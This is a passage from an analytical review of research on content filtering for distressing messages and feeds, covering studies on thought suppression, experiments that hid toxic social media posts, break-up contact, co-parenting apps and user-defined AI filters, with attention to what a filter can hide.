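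The study can't establish that suppression itself caused the benefit. The comparison group did not practise with reminders of their fears, so the benefit may have come partly from repeated exposure to those reminders. Niczyporuk mentions Anderson's suggestion that extinction and suppression may share some brain mechanisms, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. Even so, *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) argues that suppression should be an option for people with traumatic memories.

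A filter is not a form of thought suppression, and Niczyporuk excludes avoiding reminders from her definition. Mamat and Anderson's participants had to face each reminder, whereas a filter removes reminders. For the woman, the closest equivalent to their task would be to see her former partner's name, recognise that he has written something unpleasant, and turn to something else. She would get more of that practice from a notification she can leave alone than from a filter that silently hides what he wrote.

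It is also not always best to confront something distressing at once. Counsellors used to have people talk through what had happened in debriefing sessions after disasters and accidents. Niczyporuk reports that studies found these sessions ineffective or harmful, and the World Health Organization does not recommend them. Researchers have instead tried giving people an absorbing visual task, such as Tetris, soon after a trauma. In some clinical studies this cut intrusive memories by more than 60%, but a recent replication across several laboratories did not consistently support the idea. An insulting text is much less serious than a trauma, so this evidence is at most a weak reason to let the woman wait until morning.

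### Hours of coverage

After a disaster, people may see the same few images in the news for days. Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Silver surveyed 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. They asked how many hours a day people had spent on coverage in the week after the bombings, across television, radio, print, news sites and social media. *It matters what you see* (2024), a later paper from the same team, reports that people who spent more hours on coverage had more symptoms of acute stress, and that spending six or more hours a day predicted those symptoms better than having been at the bombings.

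That comparison doesn't show that watching a bombing on television is worse than being there, because people choose how much to watch, and those who are already frightened or have relatives in the city have more reason to keep watching. Rebecca Thompson and colleagues followed people over a longer period and found a cycle in which heavy exposure predicted later distress, and distress predicted more viewing when the next disaster came. Measuring people repeatedly shows which came first, but it can't rule out a lasting trait, such as a tendency to worry, that causes both.

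The reported hours of media exposure are uncertain. *Shared social identity and media transmission of trauma* describes a survey after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. Researchers added up the hours for five kinds of media, so an hour of scrolling with the television on counted as two. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, a study of the 2015 attacks in Paris, notes that participants reported their viewing from memory and that the researchers did not know how much television the participants usually watched. People who are still upset might also remember watching more than they did.

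The content of news coverage seems to matter as well as the amount. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* reports that coverage of the first anniversary of the Boston bombings was generally positive in tone, and that people who saw more of it tended to be less distressed. A filter that hid everything about the bombings would have removed this coverage along with the images of the attack.

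People with existing mental health problems may be more vulnerable to bad news. *Silent echoes* (2026) cites a study in which such people reported more depression after following the news of Hurricane Katrina, even if the storm had not affected them personally. The news may have made them worse, but people who were becoming depressed may also have followed it more closely.

The most plausible use for a filter here is to cut repetition. People learn from the first report of an attack what happened and whether they are in danger, but they learn almost nothing new from the fortieth showing of the same clip, so a filter that demoted repeats would remove little information. The surveys make this worth testing, but they can't show that it would reduce distress, because none of them assigned people to see less.

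### A prompt removed or a message left unread

This research gives some reason to think that a filter could interrupt brooding. People in a low mood feel better when something draws their attention outward, and a message they never see can't draw it back. But participants in the distraction experiments had something else to think about, and so did Wegner's students when their rebound shrank. A filter removes the message without providing anything else to think about. If the woman has nothing else to do, she can brood about last week's message or check what her former partner has posted.

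Knowing about a message she has not read could make matters worse. A placeholder that reads "1 insult hidden" resembles the white-bear instructions, because it names what she is trying not to think about. She can only guess at what he wrote, and she may imagine something worse. The meta-analysis suggests that if she is busy, trying to put the message out of her mind may make it harder to forget.

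None of these studies tested either possibility with real messages. Nolen-Hoeksema's participants had no message to read or avoid, Wegner's were told not to think about a white bear, and the disaster surveys recorded what people had already chosen to watch. The case for removing a prompt is somewhat stronger, because the distraction experiments did change people's mood. The case against leaving a message unread depends on a rebound effect that may not exist and on a few studies of mental load.

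A treatment for worry that Niczyporuk describes, in which people postpone worrying to a set time and place, may offer a middle course. An assistant could hold the hostile part of a message until seven in the evening and tell the woman that nothing in it needs an answer before then. She would still know it was there, but also when she would deal with it. Researchers could test whether this helps by randomly assigning people to immediate delivery, silent hiding, a placeholder or a set reading time, and asking them each night how long they had spent thinking about the sender.

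## Field experiments that hid or demoted hostile posts

Private messages are hard to experiment on, but a browser extension can alter a social media feed before the user reads it. Researchers have used such extensions to hide hostile posts from randomly chosen people, or move them further down the feed, and then asked those people how they felt. In the trial closest to a protective filter, people became more anxious and depressed after the extension hid hostile posts, but well-being did not change in a much larger experiment that only moved such posts down.

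### Six weeks without hostile posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited American social media users through advertisements and an online survey panel. The advertisements offered people a paid chance to improve their social media experience and did not mention filtering. Volunteers installed a desktop Chrome extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. Perspective, a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit, scored every post and comment for toxicity. In the filtered groups, the extension hid anything that scored above 0.33, meaning that at least a third of people would probably call it toxic.

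When the extension hid a post, the posts below it moved up and left no gap. On Facebook, it replaced comments with the words "Deleted comment" because the tool for removing them had been unstable in testing. On Reddit, hiding a comment also hid the replies beneath it, whatever their tone. The extension ignored advertisements and the volunteers' own posts. It also ignored direct messages, so the trial did not test a filter on messages sent from one person to another.

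The researchers randomly assigned 1,394 volunteers to four groups. For one of the two filtered groups, the filter also removed posts that scored above 0.7 for "alienation", meaning language that treats an opposing person or group as inferior, less human or not belonging.

| Group | Chance of assignment | What the extension hid | Content hidden | Toxic share of what people still saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
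| Toxicity filter | 30% | Toxic posts and comments | 7.6% | 0.07% |
| Toxicity and alienation filter | 30% | Toxic or alienating posts and comments | 9.0% | 0.03% |
| Random hiding | 20% | Posts and comments chosen by chance | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing | 0% | 7.6% |

The random group lets researchers separate the effect of losing hostile posts from the effect of losing any posts. Early in the trial, people in the two control groups saw about 320 posts and comments per active day, so a filter that removes 8% would hide roughly 25 a day.

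The researchers ran the trial twice, during the 2024 presidential campaign and in the summer of 2025. Volunteers filled in standard screening questionnaires for anxiety and depression at the start and after six and twelve weeks.

### More symptoms, and a softer headline

After six weeks, symptoms in the filtered groups had risen by 0.15σ relative to the two control groups. Anxiety rose by 0.13σ and depression by 0.16σ. The increase was spread over many symptoms, with some of the largest rises in fear that something awful might happen, trouble relaxing, poor sleep, low mood and feeling like a failure. Estimated separately, the gap was 0.17σ at week six and 0.13σ at week twelve, although fewer people answered the last questionnaire.

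The share of people above a cutoff for moderate anxiety or depression rose by 12.1 percentage points, from about 31%. The size of the rise depends partly on how the researchers scored depression. The usual depression questionnaire has nine questions and a cutoff of 10, but they left out the question about suicidal thoughts for ethical reasons. To compensate, they multiplied the score on the other eight by 9/8, which in practice lowered the cutoff on those eight questions from 10 to 9. Without the adjustment, the rise is 9.3 points.

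The questionnaires screen for symptoms and do not diagnose a disorder, so neither version means that about one person in ten became ill. Someone just below a cutoff needs only one more point to cross it, so the average changes, 0.7 points for anxiety and 1.0 for depression, better show the size of the effect.

People who had the most symptoms at the start may have fared worst. The estimated effect was 0.05σ in the quarter of volunteers with the fewest initial symptoms and 0.22σ in the quarter with the most. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real, because distressed people may be the most likely to want a filter.

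### Could the trial be wrong?

Only 699 of the 1,394 volunteers completed the six-week questionnaire, and the researchers analysed the 664 of them who had also used the extension. Losing half the sample could distort the result if filtering drove away a particular kind of person, but there is little sign that it did. About 50% of volunteers completed the questionnaire whether or not they had a filter, and giving extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out barely changed the estimate. These checks can't exclude subtler problems, such as people who felt better under the filter losing interest in the study.

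The researchers had planned to enrol about 2,578 people but found recruitment too expensive. They also built the symptom index and ran the statistics differently from their registered plan. When they used the registered methods, the effect was 0.12σ among the same 664 people and 0.14σ among all 699 who had completed the questionnaire, so those changes do not explain the result. It is more reassuring that the effect was similar in both waves, because the first result had surprised the researchers and the second wave gave them a chance to check it.

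People who had posts hidden at random ended up with 0.08σ fewer symptoms than people whose feeds stayed untouched, a difference within the range of chance. Filtering raised symptoms by 0.20σ compared with random hiding. Subtracting the first figure from the second puts filtered people about 0.12σ above people with untouched feeds, which is the relevant comparison for somebody choosing between a filter and no filter.

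The volunteers don't seem to have noticed the filtering. When the researchers asked whether their experience of social media had changed, people with filtered feeds reported no more change than the others. They also didn't switch to their phones, where the extension didn't work. But they did only about 60% of their Facebook and X use on a computer, so they could still see many hostile posts elsewhere. Jigsaw, which makes toxicity classifiers, helped fund the trial, but it would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

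### The company of hostile people

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that hostile posts also carry social information. A reader can learn from them that other people are around, what those people are fighting about and who is on her side. Removing the posts may make her feel less included.

Their main evidence is that loneliness rose by 0.34σ, more than twice as much as symptoms did. But they added the loneliness questions only after seeing the first wave's results, to look for an explanation. The 0.34σ comes from the second wave alone, about 171 people, who answered two of the three intended questions because of a programming error. In the first wave, the researchers measured loneliness at week twelve, with no earlier score for comparison, and found a rise of 0.07σ that could be due to chance. Combining the waves gives 0.21σ. Which came first is also unclear, because becoming depressed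 may make people feel lonelier.

The effect of filtering was larger in feeds with more posts from peers, growing by 0.11σ for each increase of one standard deviation in the share of such posts. The researchers couldn't see who was friends with whom, so they counted an author as a peer if the author appeared in only one volunteer's feed, had no verification badge and typically drew 20 likes or fewer. The result fits the social explanation well, because a reader learns much more about her own family from a cousin's angry post than from a celebrity's.

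The differences between platforms are harder to explain. Filtering raised symptoms by 0.17σ among heavy Facebook users, 0.21σ among heavy X users and only 0.01σ among heavy Reddit users. The Reddit result makes sense because Reddit revolves around topics more than personal ties. But peers wrote only about 10% of the posts in X feeds, compared with 20% on Facebook, yet the effect on X was at least as large as on Facebook.

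The researchers suggest that politics can make strangers' posts feel personal too. The effect was 0.19σ for Democrats and 0.16σ for Republicans, but 0.03σ for independents. It was also larger among people who saw the other party as evil, threatening or less than fully human. Most toxic political posts with a clear slant favoured the reader's own side, so the filter may often have hidden her allies' posts. But only about 9% of toxic posts on Facebook were political, compared with a quarter to a third on X, so political loyalty can explain little of what happened on Facebook. All these comparisons are correlations, because nobody assigned people to a party or to a feed with many relatives in it.

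Another possibility is that seeing other people behave badly lets readers feel good about their own behaviour. People with filtered feeds rated themselves less favourably relative to others, by 0.19σ, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anger and fear of missing out hardly changed, though with 171 people the trial could have missed moderate effects. Filtering also did not lead people to see discrimination as less common, so there is no sign that it made the world seem kinder to them.

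The trial fits poorly with the clinical argument against avoidance. According to that argument, avoidance makes an existing fear last, whereas in this trial symptoms went up. The volunteers also can't have felt relief at escaping posts they did not know about. If the social explanation is right, filtering does a separate kind of harm, which could affect people who were never afraid of anything in their feeds.

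### A feed and an inbox

The social explanation gives reasons both for and against filtering the messages from the woman's hostile former partner. He matters in her life, and the trial found more harm where more posts came from people close to the reader. But his insults are aimed at her, unlike most posts in a feed, and it is hard to see how not seeing them would make her feel more alone.

The trial is more relevant to an assistant that filters a family group chat. If a user's sister and uncle had been quarrelling there all week and the assistant removed the angry messages without telling her, she would still see birthday photographs and a question about Sunday lunch. She would be the only person at lunch who did not know about the quarrel.

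Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recommend milder designs, in which platforms label hostile posts but let users open them, treat posts from peers more leniently than posts from public figures, or let users set their own threshold. These ideas follow from the results, but the trial did not test them. A label would restore the missing information, although the experiments on warnings suggest that most people would then open the post. A user who sets up the filter herself knows that something may be missing.

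### Less scrolling and kinder posts

An earlier experiment used much the same method to measure behaviour instead of mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, followed 742 people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six weeks it also hid text with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. This removed about 7% of what that group would have seen.

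People used the platforms slightly less when the extension hid hostile posts from their feeds. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, while their time on other websites, mainly other social media, rose by 1.8 minutes a day. Their own posts and comments also became less hostile, with average toxicity falling by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. They may have adopted the milder tone of their feeds, or seen fewer remarks that provoked a sharp reply.

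A questionnaire about the user's own symptoms would not measure this possible benefit. If the woman never reads the insult, she may answer the question about Friday more civilly, and her former partner may have less to be angry about next time. The experiment covered public posts and comments, so applying its findings to a private quarrel is a guess.

Spending less time on a platform doesn't show that people are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Swearing had no such effect, and people found profane posts more entertaining than milder versions.

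Rude jokes and attacks can both get high toxicity scores. The filter in the mental-health trial may therefore have removed jokes that people enjoyed along with the attacks, which could account for some of the harm. The researchers did not hide the two kinds of post separately, so this is only a possibility.

### Moving posts down

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of re-ranking Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with 9,386 participants between September 2024 and February 2025. Three of the four researchers behind the mental-health trial also worked on this study, so its different result doesn't come from rival researchers.

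One of the five versions resembles a filter that demotes hostile posts. It scored each post for constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning, subtracted a score for hostile ones such as insults and threats, and sorted the feed by the result. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. It removed no posts, so a person who kept scrolling would still reach the hostile ones.

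The researchers surveyed participants about two months after this version began and again after about four. Well-being among the 1,400 people assigned to it differed from the control group's by only 0.003σ, with a margin of error of about 0.05σ. Their dislike of the opposing party fell slightly, by 0.042σ on an index of political polarisation.

Across all five versions, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, with a combined score that fell by 0.038σ. The questions asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them badly or seen content they thought bad for the world. Most of the decline came from two versions that added unfamiliar material to the feed. One added news, and the other replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. In the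 version that demoted hostile posts, the score fell by only 0.016σ, which could be chance. The results therefore suggest a risk in inserting content but provide little evidence against demotion.

A smaller experiment helps explain how a feed can improve without making its reader happier. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Software identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some people fewer of them and others more. Those who saw fewer reported less anger and sadness when asked in their feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting change in emotion. They did feel warmer towards the opposing party, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

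Stray and colleagues also put a question in the feed asking whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect, but they received only about 2,300 answers over the whole experiment, too few to contradict the smaller study.

### Leaving altogether

Trials in which people stopped using a platform suggest a benefit. As Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report, deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and deactivating it before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. Conversely, a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

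The World Happiness Report (2026) makes a much stronger claim. Its chapter on adolescents, which draws partly on experiments that reduced social media use, argues that social media is harming young people at the level of whole populations. The direct harms it lists include cyberbullying and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images. The two claims can both be true, because these harms are attacks on the user, whereas the adults in the mental-health trial mostly had posts removed from a general feed.

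The hiding trial is harder to reconcile with the trials of leaving. If people feel lonely when 8% of the posts in their feeds go missing, losing all of them ought to be worse. One possible explanation is that the rest of the platform does harm, for instance by encouraging people to compare their lives unfavourably with others'. If hostile posts improved a user's state by 0.15σ and everything else on the platform worsened it by 0.24σ, leaving would bring a gain of 0.09σ, while filtering alone would bring a loss of 0.15σ. These figures would reconcile the results, but they require the rest of the platform to do nearly three times as much harm as the benefit of leaving suggests.

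Whether people know they are missing something might also matter. People who deactivate an account know that they have cut themselves off and can telephone a friend, but people with a silent filter don't know that they have missed anything, so they have no reason to make up for it. None of these trials compared silent with announced filtering.

### What could reconcile the results

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on how people felt |
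|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health trial (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026) | Toxic posts and comments disappeared | 6 weeks, with a follow-up at 12 | Symptoms rose by 0.15σ |
| Piccardi and colleagues | People saw fewer or more hostile political posts | 10 days | Less anger and sadness in the feed when people saw fewer, with no lasting change |
| Stray and colleagues, demotion version | Hostile posts moved down and constructive ones up | About 4 months at the last survey | Well-being changed by 0.003σ |
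| Leaving Facebook in 2018 | The whole platform went | 4 weeks | Well-being rose by 0.09σ |

Hiding and demoting most plausibly had different results because they changed what participants saw by different amounts. The hiding extension removed nearly every toxic post from the desktop feed, whereas demotion left them all further down. Participants in the demotion experiment also spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the altered feeds, across three sites on their computers, so the change may have been too small to affect their well-being.

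The experiments also differed in what replaced the hostile posts. In the hiding trial, the next posts in the feed moved up. In the demotion experiment, the software raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or respect, which could have offset some loss of company. A version that raised constructive posts without lowering hostile ones also left well-being unchanged, so there is no sign that raising such posts helps enough to cancel a harm of 0.15σ.

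The difference in questionnaires explains less of the difference in results than it seems to. Stray and colleagues asked about good feelings, while the hiding trial measured symptoms, and a person can have more symptoms without reporting less joy. But Stray and colleagues' questions covered feeling calm and waking up rested, and trouble relaxing and poor sleep were among the symptoms that increased most under the hiding filter, so a real change of that kind should have shown up to some degree in their results.

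Study length is an even weaker explanation for this pair of results. Symptoms in the hiding trial were higher at week six and apparently still higher at week twelve, and the demotion experiment surveyed participants at about two and four months. The ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, however, may have been too short to find a lasting benefit or harm.

Chance could account for part of the difference. With a standard error of 0.05σ, an estimate must be at least about 0.10σ to be statistically significant. If the true effect of hiding is 0.05σ, a trial of this size would either miss it or overestimate it. The similar results in the two waves make it less likely that there is no effect, but the true effect may well be smaller than 0.15σ.

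In the hiding trial, the harm hardly varied with the share of toxic posts that the platforms had tried to show each person, and the estimates were slightly smaller for people with larger shares. This remains unexplained, because if losing hostile posts caused the harm, people whose feeds contained more of them should have been harmed more. People who saw many posts of all kinds did fare somewhat worse, but the increase was only about a quarter of what proportional harm would produce.

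Perhaps most of the harm comes from hiding a few posts by people the reader cares about, and hiding the other twenty or so a day hardly matters. If so, a toxicity score is a poor basis for deciding what to hide, because it doesn't reflect who wrote the post.

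## Filters people choose for ex-partners, co-parents and personal triggers

People who set up their own filters often start with the sender. Someone getting over a break-up may mute a former partner whose posts are polite, because seeing the name hurts. A toxicity filter would let those posts through. Other people filter messages from a co-parent they have to keep dealing with, or a subject such as jewellery that troubles hardly anyone else.

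People choose these filters knowingly, whereas the filter that raised volunteers' symptoms was secret. But choice makes a filter's effects harder to measure, because people who want one are probably more upset to begin with than people who don't.

### Contact after a break-up

In a diary study by David Sbarra and Robert Emery, young adults recorded their emotions for four weeks after a break-up. Contact with the former partner was associated with more sadness and more love. Contact may slow recovery, but people may also get in touch because they are sad and still in love.

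In *Facebook Surveillance of Former Romantic Partners* (2012), Marshall surveyed 464 people, mostly young American women, about a distressing break-up that had happened on average more than a year and a half earlier. Those who looked more often at the former partner's page or list of friends felt more remaining distress (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more longing for the person (0.60). Checking still predicted both after Marshall took account of offline contact, self-esteem, how painful the break-up had been and how long ago it was. The survey can't show whether checking caused these feelings, because longing is also an obvious reason to look and Marshall questioned everyone only once.

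After similar adjustments, and contrary to Marshall's prediction, respondents who had stayed Facebook friends with a former partner reported less longing and fewer negative feelings than those who had not. Marshall suggests that a stream of dull updates may wear away any remaining attraction to a former partner, while one who is out of sight keeps "an alluring mystique". If so, muting a former partner could preserve longing, much as a safety behaviour preserves fear.

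Before any adjustment, people who had stayed friends with their former partners longed for them slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.16). Marshall found less longing among them only when comparing people who checked on their former partners equally often and had similar contact offline. If staying friends tempts people to check, that comparison leaves out part of the harm. People who had stayed friends also reported less personal growth since the break-up.

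Mutes and blocks mainly prevent accidental encounters. *Social media surveillance of ex-partners linked to worse breakup recovery* (Dolan, 2025) describes newer studies by Marshall in which both deliberate checking and accidental exposure were associated with more distress, jealousy and low mood. Longing for an ex is a weaker explanation for the association with accidental exposure, because people don't seek it out. But they do choose whom to follow and how long to scroll, so the newer studies don't show whether exposure causes the distress either.

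Blocking a former partner's account may not be enough to prevent upsetting encounters with them online. Anthony Pinter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 people about such encounters on Facebook. Some had already unfriended or blocked the person, but Facebook's algorithms still showed them old memories, posts by mutual friends and suggestions to befriend the former partner's new circle. An assistant that recognised the former partner's face or name in other people's posts could catch more of these than blocking does. The researchers sought out people with upsetting experiences, so the interviews don't show how common such encounters are.

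Contact may also affect parents differently. *Contact With an Ex-Partner Is Associated With Psychological Distress After Marital Separation* (O'Hara, Grinberg and colleagues) reports on 122 recently separated adults who carried a sound recorder on three occasions over five months, so the measure of contact did not depend on their memories. People who saw their former partners more were not reliably more distressed at the time. More contact did predict more distress two months later, but only among people without children. This difference came from a follow-up analysis, and the recorder captured meetings but not messages, so the study is only weak evidence that contact is less harmful for parents.

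Avoiding a former partner's posts is also different from avoiding all thought of the break-up. PsyPost (2015) reports that repeated reflection on a break-up, even just as part of a study, sped up recovery, although Grace Larson and Sbarra had worried that going over what had happened might harm participants. Someone could mute a former partner and still talk the relationship through with a friend.

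None of these studies randomly assigned people to mute a former partner. Their correlations justify running such a trial, but they aren't enough to predict whether muting would help a particular person.

### Cleaning the draft or cleaning the delivery

Separated parents usually can't mute each other, because they have to coordinate collecting their children and splitting bills. Software can reduce the hostility between them on either the sender's or the recipient's side.

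ToneMeter, a paid extra in the American app for separated parents OurFamilyWizard, works on the sender's side. The Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information* explains that as a parent types a message, ToneMeter shows one to four bars for how emotionally charged the wording is, with a label such as "aggressive". The parent can rewrite the message or send it anyway. The other parent receives the message as sent and never learns what ToneMeter flagged.

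BestInterest, the app marketed as neutralising hostile messages, works on the recipient's side, so it doesn't need the sender's cooperation. That is its main advantage over ToneMeter, since the parents who most need ToneMeter's advice may be the least likely to take it. But BestInterest leaves the sender's behaviour unchanged and hides it from the recipient.

That difference affects what the woman can learn from a civil message. If her former partner softened it himself, it is some evidence that he can now write to her without insults, and her fear of his name could start to weaken. If her own app softened it, she learns almost nothing about him. The difference is smaller if she knows he uses ToneMeter, because she may credit the software for his civility. A controlling parent could also use the bars to find polite words for a threat.

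Other apps combine the two approaches. Divvito's assistant prompts the sender to reconsider threatening or explicit wording, and suggests a break after five messages without a reply. The recipient can also block profanities, but Divvito notifies the other parent. Peaceful Coparenting Messenger lets a paying recipient replace swear words with asterisks, cap messages at 150 characters, limit how many arrive in a day, or accept only prewritten phrases about arrangements for the children. The last option stops the other parent from sending insults through the app, so the app doesn't need to hide any.

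### Thirty mediators and nine apps

The university's researchers evaluated nine parenting apps in 2021 and 2022. Thirty divorce mediators, working in pairs, acted out quarrels over messages, children's overnight stays and similar matters. Three pairs tested each app. Most apps averaged between 3 ("poor") and 4 ("fair") on a scale from 1 ("worst possible") to 7 ("best imaginable"). The mediators liked the messaging functions but struggled with the calendars, expense records and downloads.

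The mediators also became less enthusiastic about parenting apps after using them. Many had expected every app to stop abusive messages, but only some of the apps did. Several thought ToneMeter would block aggressive messages. It doesn't, so the guide warns that it may offer "some false hope". A parent who makes the same mistake may read an insult that she expected the app to block.

Role play is a reasonable way to find a confusing button, but it is weak evidence about distress, because a mediator pretending to be furious has no children at stake and can stop at the end of the session. The researchers thought it unethical to test the apps on separated parents, since some features might put them at risk.

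No controlled trial seems to have tested whether any of these tools reduces parents' distress or conflict, or helps their children. The guide, which covers app updates as late as November 2024, states that no efficacy data are available. It mentions a small follow-up study by Michelle Irving, a member of the team, which indicates that apps can help parents set boundaries when conflict is high or the situation may be unsafe. The study doesn't show that families who use an app do better than families who use ordinary texts.

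BestInterest was not among the apps tested, so its promise to remove hostility before the user sees it is even less well tested than the features the mediators rated.

### What can go missing from a message

Filtering mistakes do little harm with a stranger's posts but can be serious with a co-parent's messages, and the most serious is removing a threat. Suppose the former partner writes, "I know what time you leave the house on Fridays." The sentence contains no insult, and a summary might reduce it to a remark about Friday's timetable. Only someone who knows the former partner's past behaviour would recognise it as a threat.

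A filter can also hide something that requires an answer. A co-parent might bury a request for consent to a child's operation in a page of abuse, or set a six o'clock deadline for objecting to a change of school. Court orders sometimes require parents to respond to each other, and a court may not excuse a parent who missed a message because an app hid it. OurFamilyWizard records when a parent opens a message and includes the time in reports parents can download for court. If an assistant opened messages on a parent's behalf, the record could make it look as if the parent had read a request they never saw.

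Filtering can also remove evidence, which parents often use these apps to collect for court. When Divvito replaces explicit language with emoticons, the exported record shows the emoticons instead of the actual words. According to the guide, judges tend to prefer parents' raw communication to messages written with AI, and a judge needs only a few examples to understand a family's conflict or recognise coercive control, a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates another. A filter that kept no originals could destroy those examples.

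Rewriting can hide that pattern from the woman too, even if every rewritten message is accurate. Over a month, she might see twenty short questions about money and pick-up times, when in the originals he demanded an explanation for every purchase and asked each time who else was in the house. If she sees only the rewritten messages, he may seem reasonable enough for her to agree to meet him alone.

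The sender may also react to being filtered. The guide advises parents who have experienced violence to consider whether blocking messages would increase the danger, since the sender may turn up in person or take revenge by refusing reasonable requests. If Peaceful Coparenting Messenger stops him from writing freely, he may put his insults in a shared calendar instead. Divvito tells him that she has blocked his swearing, which could itself start a quarrel.

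### When the sender is dangerous

Despite these risks, extinction gives her no reason to read everything he sends while the abuse continues, because her fear isn't a mistake that reading could correct.

She needs to know about threats, changes in his behaviour and anything that requires an answer, but she doesn't have to find them herself. A friend or a lawyer could read the messages and tell her what matters. Some parenting apps already allow something similar. In 2houses, for example, parents can give a lawyer or mediator read-only access. An assistant could do the same job at any hour if it recognised threats reliably and kept the original words.

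Someone who filters an ex-partner's messages would probably have fewer insults to brood over, and the ex-partner would lose an easy way to disturb their evening, though no study has measured either effect. Clinicians worry that this kind of avoidance can make fear last after the danger has gone, but that matters less while the danger is real.

It may matter later, if he becomes harmless and the filter keeps her from noticing. The university's researchers want courts to set an end date when they order parents to use an app, so that families aren't stuck with one that isn't helping. They are more concerned about bad or discontinued software than about fear, but an end date would also give her a chance to check whether his messages had changed.

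### Filters in the user's own words

A filter for personal triggers must first determine what the user wants to avoid. Language models let people explain this in ordinary sentences, and researchers have tried several prototypes. One is DIY-MOD, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's extension, which alters distressing posts without removing them. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a method for refining a filter with the user's help, and a tool called Puffin that applies it to YouTube comments. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents MAP-V, which screens recommended posts on Chinese platforms.

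| Tool | Who tried it | For how long | What is known about its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIY-MOD | 15 Reddit users | About an hour each | 9 of 75 sampled images unchanged or edited in the wrong place; no failures in 75 sampled texts |
| Promptimizer, in the lab | 16 students | About an hour and a half each | Missed about 40% of the comments that users wanted caught |
| Puffin | 10 YouTube creators | Three weeks, with about three hours' involvement each | No count; users reported mistakes about context |
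| MAP-V | 19 people | Seven days | 74.3% fewer wrongly blocked posts than a text-only filter, in a separate test on 473 difficult posts |

DIY-MOD participants shared their screens while they wrote filters and browsed Reddit. Their filters covered phobias and trauma, as well as television spoilers, student loans and child influencers. When someone typed a broad term such as "war", the software prompted them to specify what they meant. One participant liked this because a person might want the news about a war without other people's opinions of it.

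Participants said they felt more in control, and one said "the ball now is in my court". They considered the label on altered posts essential. The software attached the label even when it failed to alter a picture, and participants used the label as a cue to look away. A few worried about living in a bubble and thought the software's occasional mistakes were good for them. One of them said it wasn't psychologically healthy to feel completely in control, because the real world doesn't work that way.

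In a second study, 12 of the participants compared two altered versions of the same posts. They disliked blurs that left them guessing. One said that blurred text "makes me want to know more", a curiosity much like that which leads people to uncover screened images. They preferred edits that let them tell what was happening, such as a vaccination picture with the needle removed but the hands still making the scene clear. The software's first choice of edit matched the participant's preference 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, compared with 50% expected by chance.

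Rashed and Jahanbakhsh checked only posts that DIY-MOD had marked as altered, so their error figures leave out an important kind of error, distressing posts that the software missed. Of the 66 images it altered, four didn't match the user's filter. For example, one participant's filter for conflict in the Middle East also caught pictures of rubble unrelated to the conflict.

Promptimizer shows how hard it can be for a filter to catch everything. The user describes what to filter, and the software runs each comment through a language model five times. Inconsistent answers probably mean that the description is unclear, so the software asks the user to label those comments first. Later the user can pick a mistake, explain why it is wrong and choose among suggested corrections. In the laboratory test, students used this process to build a filter for either political hate speech or food culture.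 After three rounds, the filters still missed about four in ten of the comments that the students wanted caught, and more than a quarter of the comments they did catch were ones the students did not want caught.

Wang and colleagues selected often ambiguous comments and used a GPT-4 model from 2023 for Puffin, so current models would probably do better. But some errors occurred because the model lacked information. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two viewers insulting each other, although she wanted it to catch only attacks on herself. Another creator's filter for irrelevant comments failed because the software had no information about the video's topic.

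Interpreting the user's words too broadly causes the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who dislikes the anxiety that technology marketing causes, and whose filter then blocks a neutral introduction to a technical subject. MAP-V reduces such mistakes by having one model describe a post's contents and another judge the post only on that description. Users can also appeal a block, and the software then proposes an exception to the rule. But deciding what to block is partly a matter of taste, and the two experts who labelled the difficult posts agreed on only 79% of them.

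Users also leave things out when they describe what they want, and questions can help them fill the gaps. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they hadn't considered, while the others revised their descriptions alone. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and the rest had no preference. Among those who revised alone, preferences were almost evenly split. The study concerned feeds that people would enjoy, and they may find it harder to describe what distresses them.

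### What users' satisfaction can show

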